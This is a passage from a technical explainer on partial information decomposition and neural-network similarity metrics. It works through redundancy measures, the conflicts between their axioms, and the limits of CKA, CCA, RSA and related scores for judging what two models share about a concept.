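Finn and Lizier give a more extreme example, in which one system is always right and the other is right 75% of the time. The weaker system carries only 0.189 bits, but I_PM gives a redundancy of 1 bit, so its unique information is −0.811 bits. In both examples the weaker system adds nothing to the stronger one, so every non-negative measure gives a redundancy equal to all the information in the weaker system, which is 0.61 bits in the first example and 0.189 bits in the second.

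The objection is that bits normally measure how much information can be transmitted. A channel that carries 0.2 bits per use can transmit a 200-bit message in about 1,000 uses, but no one can send −0.2 bits. Liardi and colleagues note that researchers have long wanted non-negative atoms partly because they can be interpreted as transmitted information, like Shannon's quantities. The redundancy is hard to interpret this way too. If two systems share 0.77 bits about a concept but one of them carries only 0.61 bits about it, an observer cannot obtain the shared amount from that system.

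Signed atoms can also mislead in practice. *Signed and Unsigned Partial Information Decompositions of Continuous Network Interactions* (Milzman and Lyzinski, 2021) tested whether decompositions could find pairs of variables that interact in simulated networks modelled on biological ones. The atoms of I_PM responded whenever the variables carried a lot of information about the target, whether or not they interacted. I_min was much more specific, although it seemed to miss some real interactions.

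Reporting information and misinformation separately removes part of the problem. For two systems with the same errors, I_ccs gives 0.763 bits of shared information and 0.232 bits of shared misinformation. With independent errors, both figures are lower, as one would expect, at 0.578 bits and zero. Only subtracting misinformation from information reverses the order. I_PM's two parts, specificity and ambiguity, are also non-negative when reported separately. With independent errors, each system has no unique specificity and 0.285 bits of unique ambiguity, so by this measure only its own mistakes distinguish it from the other system. These pairs of numbers are easier to interpret than a single negative atom, but they still don't measure what anyone could transmit.

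### From network layers to human ratings

*A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) uses I_sx to study how the neurons in a layer divide up information about a label. Each atom has a smallest number of neurons that gives access to it, and the layer's *representational complexity* is the average of these numbers, weighted by the size of the atoms. It is 1 if all the information is available from single neurons.

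Their main network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It had seven layers, three of them with only five neurons each, because a full decomposition with six sources would have more than 7.8 million atoms. Each neuron could take only eight values. Without this limit, nearly every image would produce its own pattern of activity, and every layer would trivially contain all the information about the digit. The researchers trained the network 20 times from different starting points, and it reached an average accuracy of 95.1% on new images.

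Complexity fell during training and was lower in each successive layer. In a larger network for the CIFAR10 image dataset, it rose slightly at first and then fell to almost 1 in the last small layers. Two alternative measures, one based on Shannon quantities and one on the geometry of the activations, did not show the steady decline across layers. For wider layers, the researchers merged neurons into groups. If each group has two neurons, the true complexity is between the value for the groups and twice that value.

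The scores also depend on the choice of I_sx as the redundancy measure. If two neurons encode different halves of a concept, the complexity is 1.21 with I_sx, 1 with I_ccs or BROJA, and 1.5 with MMI. Ehrlich and colleagues report a complexity of 1.89, close to the maximum of 2, for two eight-level neurons whose target is the XOR of their thresholded values. For two-level neurons, the same formula gives only 1.42, because the "or" statement makes the true answer less likely, so the redundancy is −0.585 bits. In both versions, neither neuron alone carries any information about the target. The downward trends are therefore more informative than the exact scores. The study also decomposes information within one network, so it does not show what two networks share. Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions*,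 later adapted I_sx to continuous variables and applied it to data from a simulated energy management system.

Negative atoms can also occur in comparisons with people. In a design like the face study by Daube and colleagues, where a network and a model of face shape each predict a person's ratings, I_ccs would count a trial as shared only if both predictions made the actual rating more likely, or both made it less likely. This suits a test of whether the network succeeds and fails on the same faces as the shape model. But two good predictions of the same ratings are usually correlated, and I_ccs can then exceed the information in the weaker one. In the earlier Gaussian example, with correlations of 0.6 and 0.4, Van Santen and colleagues found that I_ccs leaves the admissible range when the correlation between the sources is between about 0.34 and 0.87. The weaker prediction then has negative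 unique information, even if it would improve a forecast that already used the stronger one.

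## Which requirements conflict, and which measures fail which

Researchers have proved that certain requirements contradict each other, so every measure fails at least one of them. In several cases, therefore, no better formula can eliminate the negative atoms of the pointwise measures.

### The axioms that separate the measures

The 19 measures that Liardi and colleagues review all satisfy symmetry and self-redundancy. They also satisfy *relabelling invariance*, which means that redundancy stays the same if someone renames the values of a variable one to one. The measures differ mainly on these requirements:

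- *Identity*: redundancy about the pair of sources equals the mutual information between them. A weaker form, *independent identity*, requires this only for independent sources, whose redundancy must then be zero.
- *Local positivity*: no atom is negative. A measure can satisfy this for two sources and fail for three.
- *Target chain rule*: redundancy about a target with two components is the redundancy about one component plus the average redundancy about the other once the first is known.
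- *Source–target dependence*: redundancy depends only on the table of each source with the target.
- *Blackwell property*: a source has no unique information exactly when it is a garbling of the other source.
- *Additivity*: if two groups of variables have nothing to do with each other, the redundancy of the combined system is the sum of the two redundancies.
- *Continuity*: a small change in the probabilities causes only a small change in redundancy.

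In the different-halves case, MMI's 1 bit violates additivity as well as independent identity, because the halves of the concept are unrelated and only one system carries information about each half. Continuity matters whenever researchers estimate probabilities from samples. The Gács–Körner measure is not continuous, so slight noise can reduce its value to zero.

### Three systems and an exclusive-or

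With three systems, there are more kinds of atom than shared, unique and synergistic. One atom, for example, is the information available from the first system alone and also from the second and third together, but not from either of those two alone. Each atom corresponds to a different list of the smallest groups of systems that give access to it. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, compare the number of atoms, which is a Dedekind number minus two, with the number of equations that Shannon's quantities supply:

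| Systems | Atoms | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |

A redundancy measure has to supply the rest. The redundancy lattice, which arranges the atoms, treats information like the contents of sets. It uses the inclusion–exclusion principle, by which the size of the union of two sets is the sum of their sizes minus the size of their overlap. Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, stresses that this is an analogy and that information does not formally have to follow it.

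An example shows where the analogy causes problems. Three networks process people's statements. One encodes whether a statement is true, another whether the speaker believes it, and the third whether the speaker is right about it. Truth and belief are independent fair bits. The speaker is right when they match, so the third network's output is the negated exclusive-or of the other two. The target records all three facts.

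Rauh and colleagues used this system in 2014 to prove that no measure can combine the original axioms, local positivity and identity for three sources. In the version by Matthias and colleagues, the proof goes as follows:

1. Each network carries 1 bit about the target, which makes 3 bits in total. Together they carry only 2 bits, because any two outputs determine the third.
2. If no atom is negative, three amounts of 1 bit fit into 2 bits only if they overlap. At least one pair of networks must therefore have positive redundancy.
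3. Take the networks for truth and belief. Truth and belief determine whether the belief is correct, so the target has just four values, one for each combination of truth and belief. By relabelling invariance, the redundancy about the target equals the redundancy about the pair (truth, belief).
4. The two networks are independent, so independent identity sets this redundancy to zero.
5. The same argument works for the other two pairs, which contradicts step 2.

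The original theorem assumed monotonicity, the full identity property and, implicitly, relabelling invariance. Matthias and colleagues show that local positivity, independent identity and relabelling invariance are enough for a contradiction with three or more sources. Any two of these three requirements are compatible. With two sources, BROJA satisfies all three.

MMI satisfies local positivity and relabelling invariance, so it must violate independent identity. It assigns 1 bit to the information all three networks share and another bit to the information available from any two of them together, even though the outputs of any two networks are unrelated. A measure that satisfies independent identity must produce a negative atom instead. If it also assigns 0 bits to the information all three networks share, the atoms that require a combination of networks add up to −1 bit.

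Van Santen and colleagues connect the conflict to a known oddity of Shannon's quantities. When the entropies of three sources are drawn as overlapping circles, the central region can be negative, and here it is −1 bit. They prove that when the target lists the sources, a non-negative decomposition can have zero overlap on every pair of source groups if and only if no region of this diagram is negative.

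### One bit by one route, zero by the other

A more basic conflict needs only two systems and does not involve identity. It concerns the chain rule, which Shannon's mutual information obeys: the information about two facts is the information about one, plus the information about the other given the first. Written for redundancy, the rule is

R(Y₁, Y₂) = R(Y₁) + R(Y₂ | Y₁)

where the last term is the average redundancy about Y₂ among inputs with the same value of Y₁. The order of the two facts should make no difference.

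The networks for truth and belief stay the same, and the target records whether the statement is true and whether the speaker's belief is correct. Suppose a measure satisfies the three original axioms.

Starting with truth gives a total of zero, because both terms are zero. The first is zero because the belief network carries no information about truth, and redundancy cannot exceed what the weaker source carries. The second is zero because the truth network always gives the same output for statements with the same truth value, so among those statements it carries no information about whether the belief is correct.

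Starting with the correctness of the belief gives 1 bit. The first term is again zero, because neither network alone carries any information about correctness. Among statements whose speakers are right, belief and truth are the same, so each network fully determines the truth and is a function of the other. The axioms therefore require a redundancy of 1 bit. The same holds among statements whose speakers are wrong, because reversing the belief gives the truth.

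The two totals should be equal but differ, so no measure can satisfy both the chain rule and the original axioms. Liardi et al. and Matthias et al. found this independently. Matthias et al. also show that the proof needs only two things from the axioms: a source with no information about the target shares none with other sources, and two sources that each determine the target share all the information about it.

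Only I_PM and I_sx satisfy the chain rule. Their values for the same example, in bits, show what they give up:

| Step | Original axioms | I_PM | I_sx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 1 | 0.415 |
| Correctness of belief, given truth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 0 | 1 | 0.415 |
| Correctness of belief | 0 | 0 | −0.585 |
| Truth, given correctness of belief | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | 1 | 1 | 0.415 |

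By I_PM, the two networks share 1 bit about truth, although the belief network alone is useless for judging truth. The negative I_sx value is the earlier exclusive-or result, in which the "or" statement misleads an observer. Matthias and colleagues regard this as a principled reason to drop the rule that an uninformative source shares nothing, but they hold that any measure that drops it must be justified.

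Matthias and colleagues prove that the chain rule and local positivity imply identity, so a measure that keeps both cannot avoid the conflict by giving up identity. Finn and Lizier had proved a similar conflict in 2018 with identity among the assumptions, and they saw it as evidence of problems with identity.

### Concepts with several features

Many concepts consist of several features, and a natural way to measure what two systems share about one is to go through its features one by one. Liardi and colleagues warn that, for any measure that satisfies the original axioms, the result can depend on the order in which the features are taken and generally cannot be combined with a result about the whole concept.

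The choice of inputs can have the same effect. The truth and belief networks share 1 bit about truth if the test set contains only statements whose speakers are right, but none if it contains all statements. The networks are the same in both tests, and every measure that satisfies the original axioms gives these two values.

Matthias and colleagues also construct a measure that adds up the features in a fixed order. It satisfies the chain rule and local positivity but not relabelling invariance. If truth comes first, each network has 1 bit of unique information. If the correctness of the belief comes first, the same two networks have 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. A researcher who used such a measure would need a reason to put one feature first.

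BROJA's redundancy, like I_min's, can fall when the target becomes more detailed. If the concept is present only when the statement is true and the speaker believes it, BROJA gives the two networks some redundancy about the concept, but none about the pair of facts that define it. Liardi and colleagues restate a theorem that covers any measure whose redundancy is never negative. If the measure satisfies independent identity and its redundancy never falls when the target becomes more detailed, then independent systems have zero redundancy about any concept built from their outputs. A measure that gives positive redundancy in such cases must therefore violate independent identity, as MMI does, or its redundancy must sometimes fall as the target becomes more detailed.

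### From pairs of systems to larger groups

*The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2025) uses the three-network example to compare the decomposition of a group with the decompositions of its pairs. Independent identity gives every pair zero redundancy, so each network has 1 bit of unique information relative to each of the others. In the three-way decomposition, the truth network's bit can be in two atoms, one for information that no other network provides and one for information that the other two also provide together. The same is true of the other two networks' bits. The atoms for all three networks therefore add up to 3 bits, but the group carries only 2.

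The 3 bits lead to a contradiction only if the remaining atoms cannot be negative. Liardi and colleagues point out that a closely related lemma by Lyu and his co-authors relies on this unstated assumption.

Lyu and colleagues build a second system from three separate exclusive-or triples of bits. Each source holds one bit from every triple, and the target contains one bit from each source. Every source again provides 1 bit that the other two can also provide together, but the target bits are now independent, so the total is 3 bits. According to Lyu and colleagues, the two systems have identical atoms but different totals, so no fixed rule for adding atoms can be right for both. Allowing negative atoms would also avoid this conclusion, because the atoms that require a combination of sources could add up to −1 bit in the three-network example and to zero in the larger one.

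Claims that many models share one concept often rest on pairwise comparisons, which can mislead. In the three-network example, the pairwise results imply 3 separate bits, but the group has only 2. Pairwise results can also suggest that all the networks share a feature when they don't. If a concept has three independent features and each of three networks encodes a different two of them, every pair of networks has a feature in common, but no feature is common to all three.

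A claim about the whole group requires the redundancy of all its members at once. That is a single atom, so reporting it for five models doesn't require calculating all 7,579. But eight of the 19 measures, including BROJA, are defined only for two sources. Monotonicity also means that the shared information cannot exceed what the weakest member carries, so one poor model could bring it close to zero in a collection as large as the 162 vision models that Mahner and colleagues studied.

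### The 19 measures

The table below leaves out the requirements that all 19 measures satisfy. It also leaves out the target chain rule, which only I_PM and I_sx satisfy. "Both identities" means identity and independent identity.

| Measure | What counts as sharing | Main axioms it fails | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | An equal amount of information about each value of the target | Both identities, Blackwell, additivity | Any number |
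| MMI | An equal amount of information overall | Both identities, Blackwell, additivity | Any number |
| I_RDR (reachable decision regions) | Equal usefulness for a yes-or-no question about each value | Both identities, Blackwell, additivity | Any number |
| BROJA | Equal usefulness for decisions | None of the others | Two |
| I_δ (deficiency) | What remains after subtracting the failure to imitate the other source | Additivity | Two |
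| I_red | Beliefs that responses from either source could produce | Additivity; continuity if some combinations never occur | Two |
| I_≺ (Kolchinsky's measure) | The most informative garbling of every source | Identity, local positivity, continuity | Any number |
| I_RR | An equal amount, scaled by the association between the sources | Identity, source–target dependence, Blackwell, additivity | Two |
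| I_dep | Information that a source's link with the target does not add to the other links | Source–target dependence, Blackwell, additivity | Two |
| I_IG | Co-information plus the distance to the nearest model without synergy | Both identities, source–target dependence, Blackwell, additivity | Two |
| I_CT | Information that survives passing through the other source | Local positivity, source–target dependence, Blackwell, additivity | Any number |
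| I_RAV | The highest co-information with a function of the sources | Local positivity from three sources, source–target dependence, Blackwell, additivity, continuity | Any number |
| I_∧ (Gács–Körner) | A variable that every source determines | Identity, local positivity, source–target dependence, Blackwell, continuity | Any number |
| I_alpha | A variable that adds nothing to any source | Identity, local positivity, source–target dependence, Blackwell, continuity | Any number |
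| I_MES | The association between the sources that the target explains | Monotonicity, local positivity, Blackwell | Two |
| I_do | The same | Monotonicity, local positivity, Blackwell | Two |
| I_PM | The smaller exclusion of possibilities on each input | Both identities, monotonicity, local positivity, source–target dependence, Blackwell, additivity | Any number |
| I_sx | Possibilities that both responses exclude on each input | Both identities, monotonicity, local positivity, source–target dependence, Blackwell, additivity | Any number |
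| I_ccs | A common change of belief on each input | Identity, monotonicity, local positivity, source–target dependence, Blackwell, additivity, continuity | Any number |

Most entries follow the review by Liardi and colleagues, but a few of its verdicts need correcting. The review lists I_∧ as depending only on the source–target tables, but I_∧ gives 0.531 bits for the same-errors case and zero for the independent-errors case, even though both cases have the same tables. Kolchinsky's measure does depend only on the tables; the review's appendix is correct about this, but its summary table is wrong. The review also says I_RDR has the Blackwell property, but in the different-halves case I_RDR gives neither system any unique information, although neither is a garbling of the other.

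I_IG gives zero redundancy for different halves, as independent identity requires, but violates that requirement when the two independent bits are each 1 on 90% of inputs, where it gives about 0.12 bits.

### Why the longest list of axioms does not win

BROJA satisfies 16 axioms, the most of any measure, and I_ccs satisfies 5, the fewest. Twenty of the review's axioms apply to two sources. Liardi and colleagues entered the known theorems into an automatic theorem prover and found that, given the original axioms, only the target chain rule must be dropped in the two-source case. As far as anyone knows, a measure could therefore satisfy the other 19, but none does, which Liardi and colleagues take as a hint that there are more conflicts to discover.

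The number of axioms a measure satisfies is a poor guide to which measure is best, partly because the axioms overlap. For example, identity implies independent identity, and monotonicity and self-redundancy together imply that redundancy is never negative. At least six of the 16 axioms BROJA satisfies follow from the other ten. Liardi and colleagues find that about a quarter of the axioms are enough to reproduce the main divisions between the measures. The count can also differ for a single quantity. I_MES and I_do are identical by the review's own formulas, but the review marks only I_do as differentiable and so counts one more axiom for it.

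Satisfying an axiom can also be a disadvantage for a particular claim. BROJA satisfies source–target dependence, but that property prevents its redundancy from distinguishing identical errors from independent ones. The zero-overlap decomposition can distinguish them, but it fails both source–target dependence and the Blackwell property.

BROJA's score also benefits from its restriction to two sources, because the three-network example doesn't apply to it. The example does apply to I_ccs, which works for any number of sources.

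### The ways out and their costs

*Accepting negative atoms* resolves the three-source conflict and keeps relabelling invariance and independent identity, but the atoms no longer measure information that anyone could transmit. Negative atoms alone do not satisfy the chain rule. A measure must also either allow an uninformative source to share information or treat two fully informative sources as not sharing everything. I_ccs does neither, so it fails the chain rule despite its negative atoms.

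*Dropping relabelling invariance* lets redundancy depend on what the target's values mean and how the target is composed. In the three-network example, this blocks step 3 of the proof, because a target that lists three facts need not have the same redundancy as one that lists two of them. Liardi and colleagues report that Chicharro defends this option, and they consider it viable when researchers care about the mechanism that produced the target. Matthias and colleagues think relabelling invariance is the least negotiable of the requirements, and compare losing it to being certain about tomorrow's temperature in Celsius but uncertain about it in Fahrenheit. Without it, two researchers studying a shared concept could describe the same facts differently and get different amounts of sharing. None of the 19 measures uses this option.

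Kolchinsky gives up inclusion–exclusion and defines redundancy and union information separately. Union information is the information that at least one source provides, measured as the least that any channel can carry if every source is a garbling of it. Synergy is whatever the whole group carries beyond that. In the three-network example, each pair has zero redundancy, the union information is 2 bits and the synergy is zero. Under inclusion–exclusion, zero redundancy would have made the union information 3 bits, more than the networks carry together.

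This approach produces two kinds of unique information, one calculated from redundancy and the other from the union. Their values are 0.23 and 0.19 bits for the earlier pair of classifiers, one with only false alarms and the other with only misses. Matthias and colleagues object that the result is no longer a decomposition of mutual information. They argue that if information in a source is either shared or not shared, the shared and unshared amounts should add up to the total, and that the same reasoning applies to every other sum in the framework. The objection matters less to a researcher who only wants to know how much information is shared, since that does not require the parts to add up.

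*Coarsening the lattice* means distinguishing fewer atoms. Liardi and colleagues describe a proposal by Ay and colleagues that reconciles local positivity with identity by merging several redundancy atoms. Lyu and colleagues propose a reduced lattice with ten atoms for three variables when the target is those variables themselves. In the three-network example, this lattice has three non-zero atoms of 1 bit each, and a modified rule omits one of them from the sum to give the correct total of 2 bits. Their second system shows that this repair does not work for targets in general. A coarser lattice also discards detail about which models share information with each other, which is often the reason for comparing several models.

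Comparing only two systems on a yes-or-no label such as "animal" can avoid the choice, because both proofs require a target with at least four values and the identity conflict also requires three systems. In that setting, BROJA, I_dep and the zero-overlap decomposition all have no negative atoms, but they define sharing differently.

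## Similarity metrics that compare whole representations

Researchers often compare two neural networks by running the same inputs through both, recording the activations in one layer of each, and calculating a single score for how similar the activations are. The most common scores have no target variable, so on their own they do not measure what the two networks share about "animal" or any other concept.

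### Five metrics

Let X1 be a table with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each neuron in the first network, and let X2 be the same for the second network. We subtract each column's mean from its entries and write ‖·‖ for the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) dates from a 1936 paper by the statistician Harold Hotelling. It finds two weighted sums, one of each network's neurons, that have the highest possible correlation, ρ₁. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, with correlations ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on. A common summary score is the average of the squared correlations.

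*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues popularised in 2019, uses the covariances between individual neurons. The linear version is:

CKA = ‖X1ᵀX2‖² / (‖X1ᵀX1‖ × ‖X2ᵀX2‖)

The numerator adds up the squared covariance of every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other. The denominator scales the score to lie between 0 and 1.

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) comes from a 2008 neuroscience paper by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini. It builds a dissimilarity matrix for each system, like those in the sound study by Ferreyra and colleagues, and correlates the corresponding entries of the two matrices.

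*Procrustes distance* is what remains after rotating or reflecting one representation to fit the other as closely as possible:

P² = min ‖X1 − X2Q‖² = ‖X1‖² + ‖X2‖² − 2 × (sum of the singular values of X1ᵀX2)

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q.

For each input, *mutual nearest neighbours*, from a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, finds the k other inputs closest to it in each network. The score is the average fraction of these neighbours that the two networks share.

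The metrics differ in which changes to a representation leave the score the same. The table follows the survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), *Similarity of Neural Network Models*:

| Metric | Rotation | Equal rescaling of all neurons | Any invertible linear transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Same | Same | Same |
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Changes |
| RSA | Depends on the dissimilarity | Same for usual choices | Changes |
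| Procrustes distance | Same | Changes, unless normalised first | Changes |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Same | Same | Changes |

Researchers disagreed early on about the last column. Maithra Raghu and colleagues, who brought CCA into deep learning in 2017, argued that the score should not depend on invertible linear transformations, because a network's next layer could undo them. Kornblith and colleagues replied that such a score treats all full-rank representations as equivalent when there are more neurons than inputs. They also pointed out that these transformations affect training.

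### An irrelevant bit

Suppose two networks process photographs. Both strongly encode whether a photograph was taken outdoors, as +3 or −3. The first also encodes whether it shows an animal, as +1 or −1. The second instead encodes whether it is in portrait format, also as +1 or −1. The three properties are independent, and each holds for half of the photographs.

The only covariance between the networks comes from the outdoor bit and equals 9, so the numerator of CKA is 81. Within each network the variances are 9 and 1, so each factor in the denominator is √(81 + 1) = √82. Linear CKA is therefore 81/82, or about 0.99. But the second network carries no information about animals, so the networks' shared information about them is 0 under every non-negative measure.

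The opposite error is just as easy to construct. If both networks encode the animal bit at strength 1 and each encodes a different irrelevant bit at strength 3, both determine the concept completely, so every non-negative measure gives 1 bit of redundancy.

| Score | Only the irrelevant bit in common | Only the concept in common |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| RSA with squared distances | 0.988 | 0.012 |
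| Squared Procrustes distance after normalising (0 to 2) | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Redundancy about the concept, in bits | 0 | 1 |

CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance give more weight to the features that vary most. CCA removes the differences in strength, but it still cannot distinguish a shared concept from a shared irrelevant feature. If the irrelevant bit had ten times the strength of the other bits, CKA would be 0.9999, so no threshold below 1 guarantees any shared information about a given concept. If CKA is exactly 1, the two representations are the same apart from rotation and scale, so they carry the same information about everything on those inputs.

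The mutual nearest neighbours score depends on k, the number of neighbours considered for each input. Suppose two representations share only the irrelevant outdoor bit, and a little independent noise breaks the ties between inputs. If k is half the number of photographs, each photograph's neighbours are those with the same outdoor bit, and the score is 1. If k is a quarter of the number of photographs, the score is about 0.5. With 10 neighbours among 1,000 photographs, it is about 0.02, twice the level expected by chance.

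### CKA in the four cases

When each system's response is a single number, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two responses. Coding "animal" as 1 and "no animal" as −1 gives these values:

| Case | What it was built to show | Linear CKA | Admissible redundancy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors | The systems are identical, mistakes included | 1 | 0.531 |
| Independent errors | The systems are equally accurate but make separate mistakes | 0.41 | 0.320 to 0.531 |
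| Different halves | Equal amounts of information can have different content | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Different inputs | The systems inform an observer about the same concept on different inputs | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |

With independent errors, the rate of agreement is 0.82 and the rate of disagreement is 0.18, so the correlation is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 and CKA is 0.64², or about 0.41.

CKA separates identical from independent mistakes, which BROJA's redundancy does not, and it gives zero for different halves. These results look sensible because the systems in these cases encode little besides the concept. But CKA is calculated without using the concept, so two systems that guess at random but always agree also have a CKA of 1, even though they share no information about animals.

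The CKA of zero for different inputs also depends on the arbitrary choice to code "no answer" as 0, halfway between the two labels. If the codes are instead 0 for "no answer", 1 for "no animal" and 2 for "animal", CKA rises to 0.67, although each response contains the same information. All 19 redundancy measures give the same result for both codings.

### Canonical correlations as shared information

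For Gaussian data, the canonical correlations determine the mutual information between the two networks:

I(X1;X2) = −½ Σ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²)

The usual average of squared correlations cannot replace this sum, because pairs of networks with the same average can have different mutual information. A pair with correlations of 0.9 and 0 has 1.20 bits, while a pair with two correlations of 0.636 has 0.75 bits. The average is 0.405 for both pairs.

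I(X1;X2) is "shared information" in the sense of a decomposition only if the target is the pair of representations itself and the redundancy measure satisfies the identity property, which sets redundancy about the pair equal to I(X1;X2). With this target, the outdoor bit counts as much as the animal bit. MMI lacks the identity property, and under it redundancy about the pair would be infinite for continuous activations, because each representation determines itself to unlimited precision.

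### The tasks behind CKA and CCA

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that CKA and CCA also have targets built in. Their derivation starts from a single task and then averages over many:

1. Choose a task z, which assigns a number to every input. For example, z could be +1 for animals and −1 for everything else.
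2. Find the best linear readout of z from the first network, with a penalty on large weights. Each neuron's weight is then proportional to its covariance with z, and the readout is proportional to K1z, where K1 = X1X1ᵀ.
3. Do the same for the second network, with K2 = X2X2ᵀ. Multiply the two readouts input by input and add up the products. This gives the agreement on the task, zᵀK1K2z.
4. Average over a distribution of tasks in which the values for different inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The average is the trace of K1K2, which equals ‖X1ᵀX2‖², the numerator of CKA.
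5. Divide by the geometric mean of each network's average agreement with itself. The result is linear CKA.

The same steps give CCA if the penalty is on the variance of the readout instead of the size of the weights. Encoding a feature more strongly then does not raise the similarity score.

In the example where the networks share one irrelevant bit, their agreement is 81 on the outdoor task and zero on the animal and portrait tasks. Each network's agreement with itself is 81 for the outdoor bit and 1 for its other bit. The score of 81/82 therefore reflects almost entirely how the networks distinguish outdoor photographs from indoor ones.

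The comparison depends on an implicit choice of task distribution. Labelling each photograph by a coin flip satisfies the condition in step 4, but it makes a task that marks an arbitrary set of photographs as likely as "animal". Harvey and colleagues note that a researcher with a specific hypothesis could keep z fixed. With "animal" as the only task, the agreement in the example is zero, as it should be. Even with a fixed task, agreement does not measure redundancy, because two identical networks have a normalised agreement of 1 whether they recognise animals well or badly, unless they perform exactly at chance.

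The derivation also explains how Procrustes distance relates to the other scores. Let D² be the average squared difference between the two readouts, and let m be the effective number of dimensions in which K1 and K2 differ. If both representations are normalised to a total size of 1, then:

P⁴/m ≤ D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/m

A small Procrustes distance guarantees similar readouts on average. The reverse holds only if m is small, because a difference spread over many dimensions has little effect on the average task.

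### Similar scores from differently organised networks

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, criticise RSA and CKA for a different reason. They trained small image networks to classify handwritten MNIST digits, 20 in the ordinary way and 20 with an extra training term that pushed hidden neurons to specialise in particular digits. Both kinds reached an accuracy of about 98.5%. The researchers then measured how similar each kind was to ordinary networks:

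| Score | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of how the neurons are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Only the last score, which compares the neurons' response profiles, differed significantly. On heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks averaged 31.8% accuracy and the specialised ones 28.2%. In recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, well-chosen subsets of 5% of the neurons gave scores close to the maximum.

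The experiment is convincing because the researchers changed the organisation directly and left accuracy almost the same. A redundancy measure that treats whole layers as sources would probably miss the difference too, since the information in a layer does not depend on how that information is distributed among its neurons. Detecting the difference would require treating neurons or groups of neurons as separate sources, as Ehrlich and colleagues did within a single network. Bertram and colleagues conclude that their results limit what the metrics can support but do not invalidate the metrics.

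### Similar outputs from different representations

Networks can also give nearly the same outputs and have very different representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied models that assign a vector to each input and each label and calculate the label's probability from the inner product of the two. Many classifiers and language models work this way. If two such models have exactly the same output probabilities, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, an invertible linear transformation turns one model's input vectors into the other's, so CCA would give a perfect score.

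Nielsen and colleagues proved that this conclusion can fail even when the outputs differ only slightly. In a model with confident predictions, the inputs with each label form a cluster near that label's vector. Rearranging the clusters and their label vectors, so that the trucks lie between the cars and the horses instead of between the cars and the ships, does not change the most likely label for any input. It changes only the small probabilities of the other labels, and lengthening the label vectors makes these as small as desired. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation stayed at or below 0.001.

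If the target is the label that both models predict, both representations determine it, so every non-negative measure counts all of the information about the label as shared. But CCA is almost zero. This is the reverse of the irrelevant-bit problem, and it occurs here without any irrelevant information.

A similar rearrangement appeared in practice when the researchers trained a network twice on CIFAR-10 images with two-dimensional representations. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. The divergence between the outputs was about 1.1, which is not small for ten labels, so the result is better evidence about models that perform equally well than about models with nearly equal outputs. The researchers also defined a stricter distance between output distributions, based on how differences in log-probability vary across inputs and labels. When this distance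 is small, the representations must be similar. On synthetic data, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar representations.

### Uses without a concept

Defenders of the metrics can reply that many comparisons are not about a concept. Klabunde and colleagues list studies of how representations change during training, how width and depth affect them, and how supervised networks differ from unsupervised ones. Engineers also use similarity scores to evaluate *distillation*, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, and to choose members for an ensemble. Choosing one target concept in these cases would discard most of what the researcher wants to compare. The metrics also do not need labels, which makes them easier to use.

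Harvey and colleagues add a functional argument for comparing representations by what a linear readout can extract, since a later layer or brain region can easily use that information. Rotating or shifting a representation does not affect the accuracy of a regularised readout, and largely the same changes leave CKA unchanged. An average over many tasks is a reasonable summary when no one knows which tasks a representation will serve. It is a poor substitute for testing a particular task that matters, because a safety-relevant concept may account for very little of the representation's variance.

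### Do models converge on one representation?

The most prominent use of these metrics is to test the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that, as networks grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from images or text. Their main evidence came from 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. Stronger language models shared more of each item's 10 nearest neighbours with vision models. CKA showed only "a very weak trend", according to their paper as quoted in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026).

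Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons why larger networks can score higher without being more alike. First, wider networks can score higher by chance. For example, if two networks each produced 1,024 independent random numbers for each of 1,024 inputs, their linear CKA would be about 0.5. Second, researchers often report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues randomly re-paired the inputs many times and repeated the search for the best layers each time. A calibrated score is above zero only if the real pairing scores higher than about 95% of the random ones.

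They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

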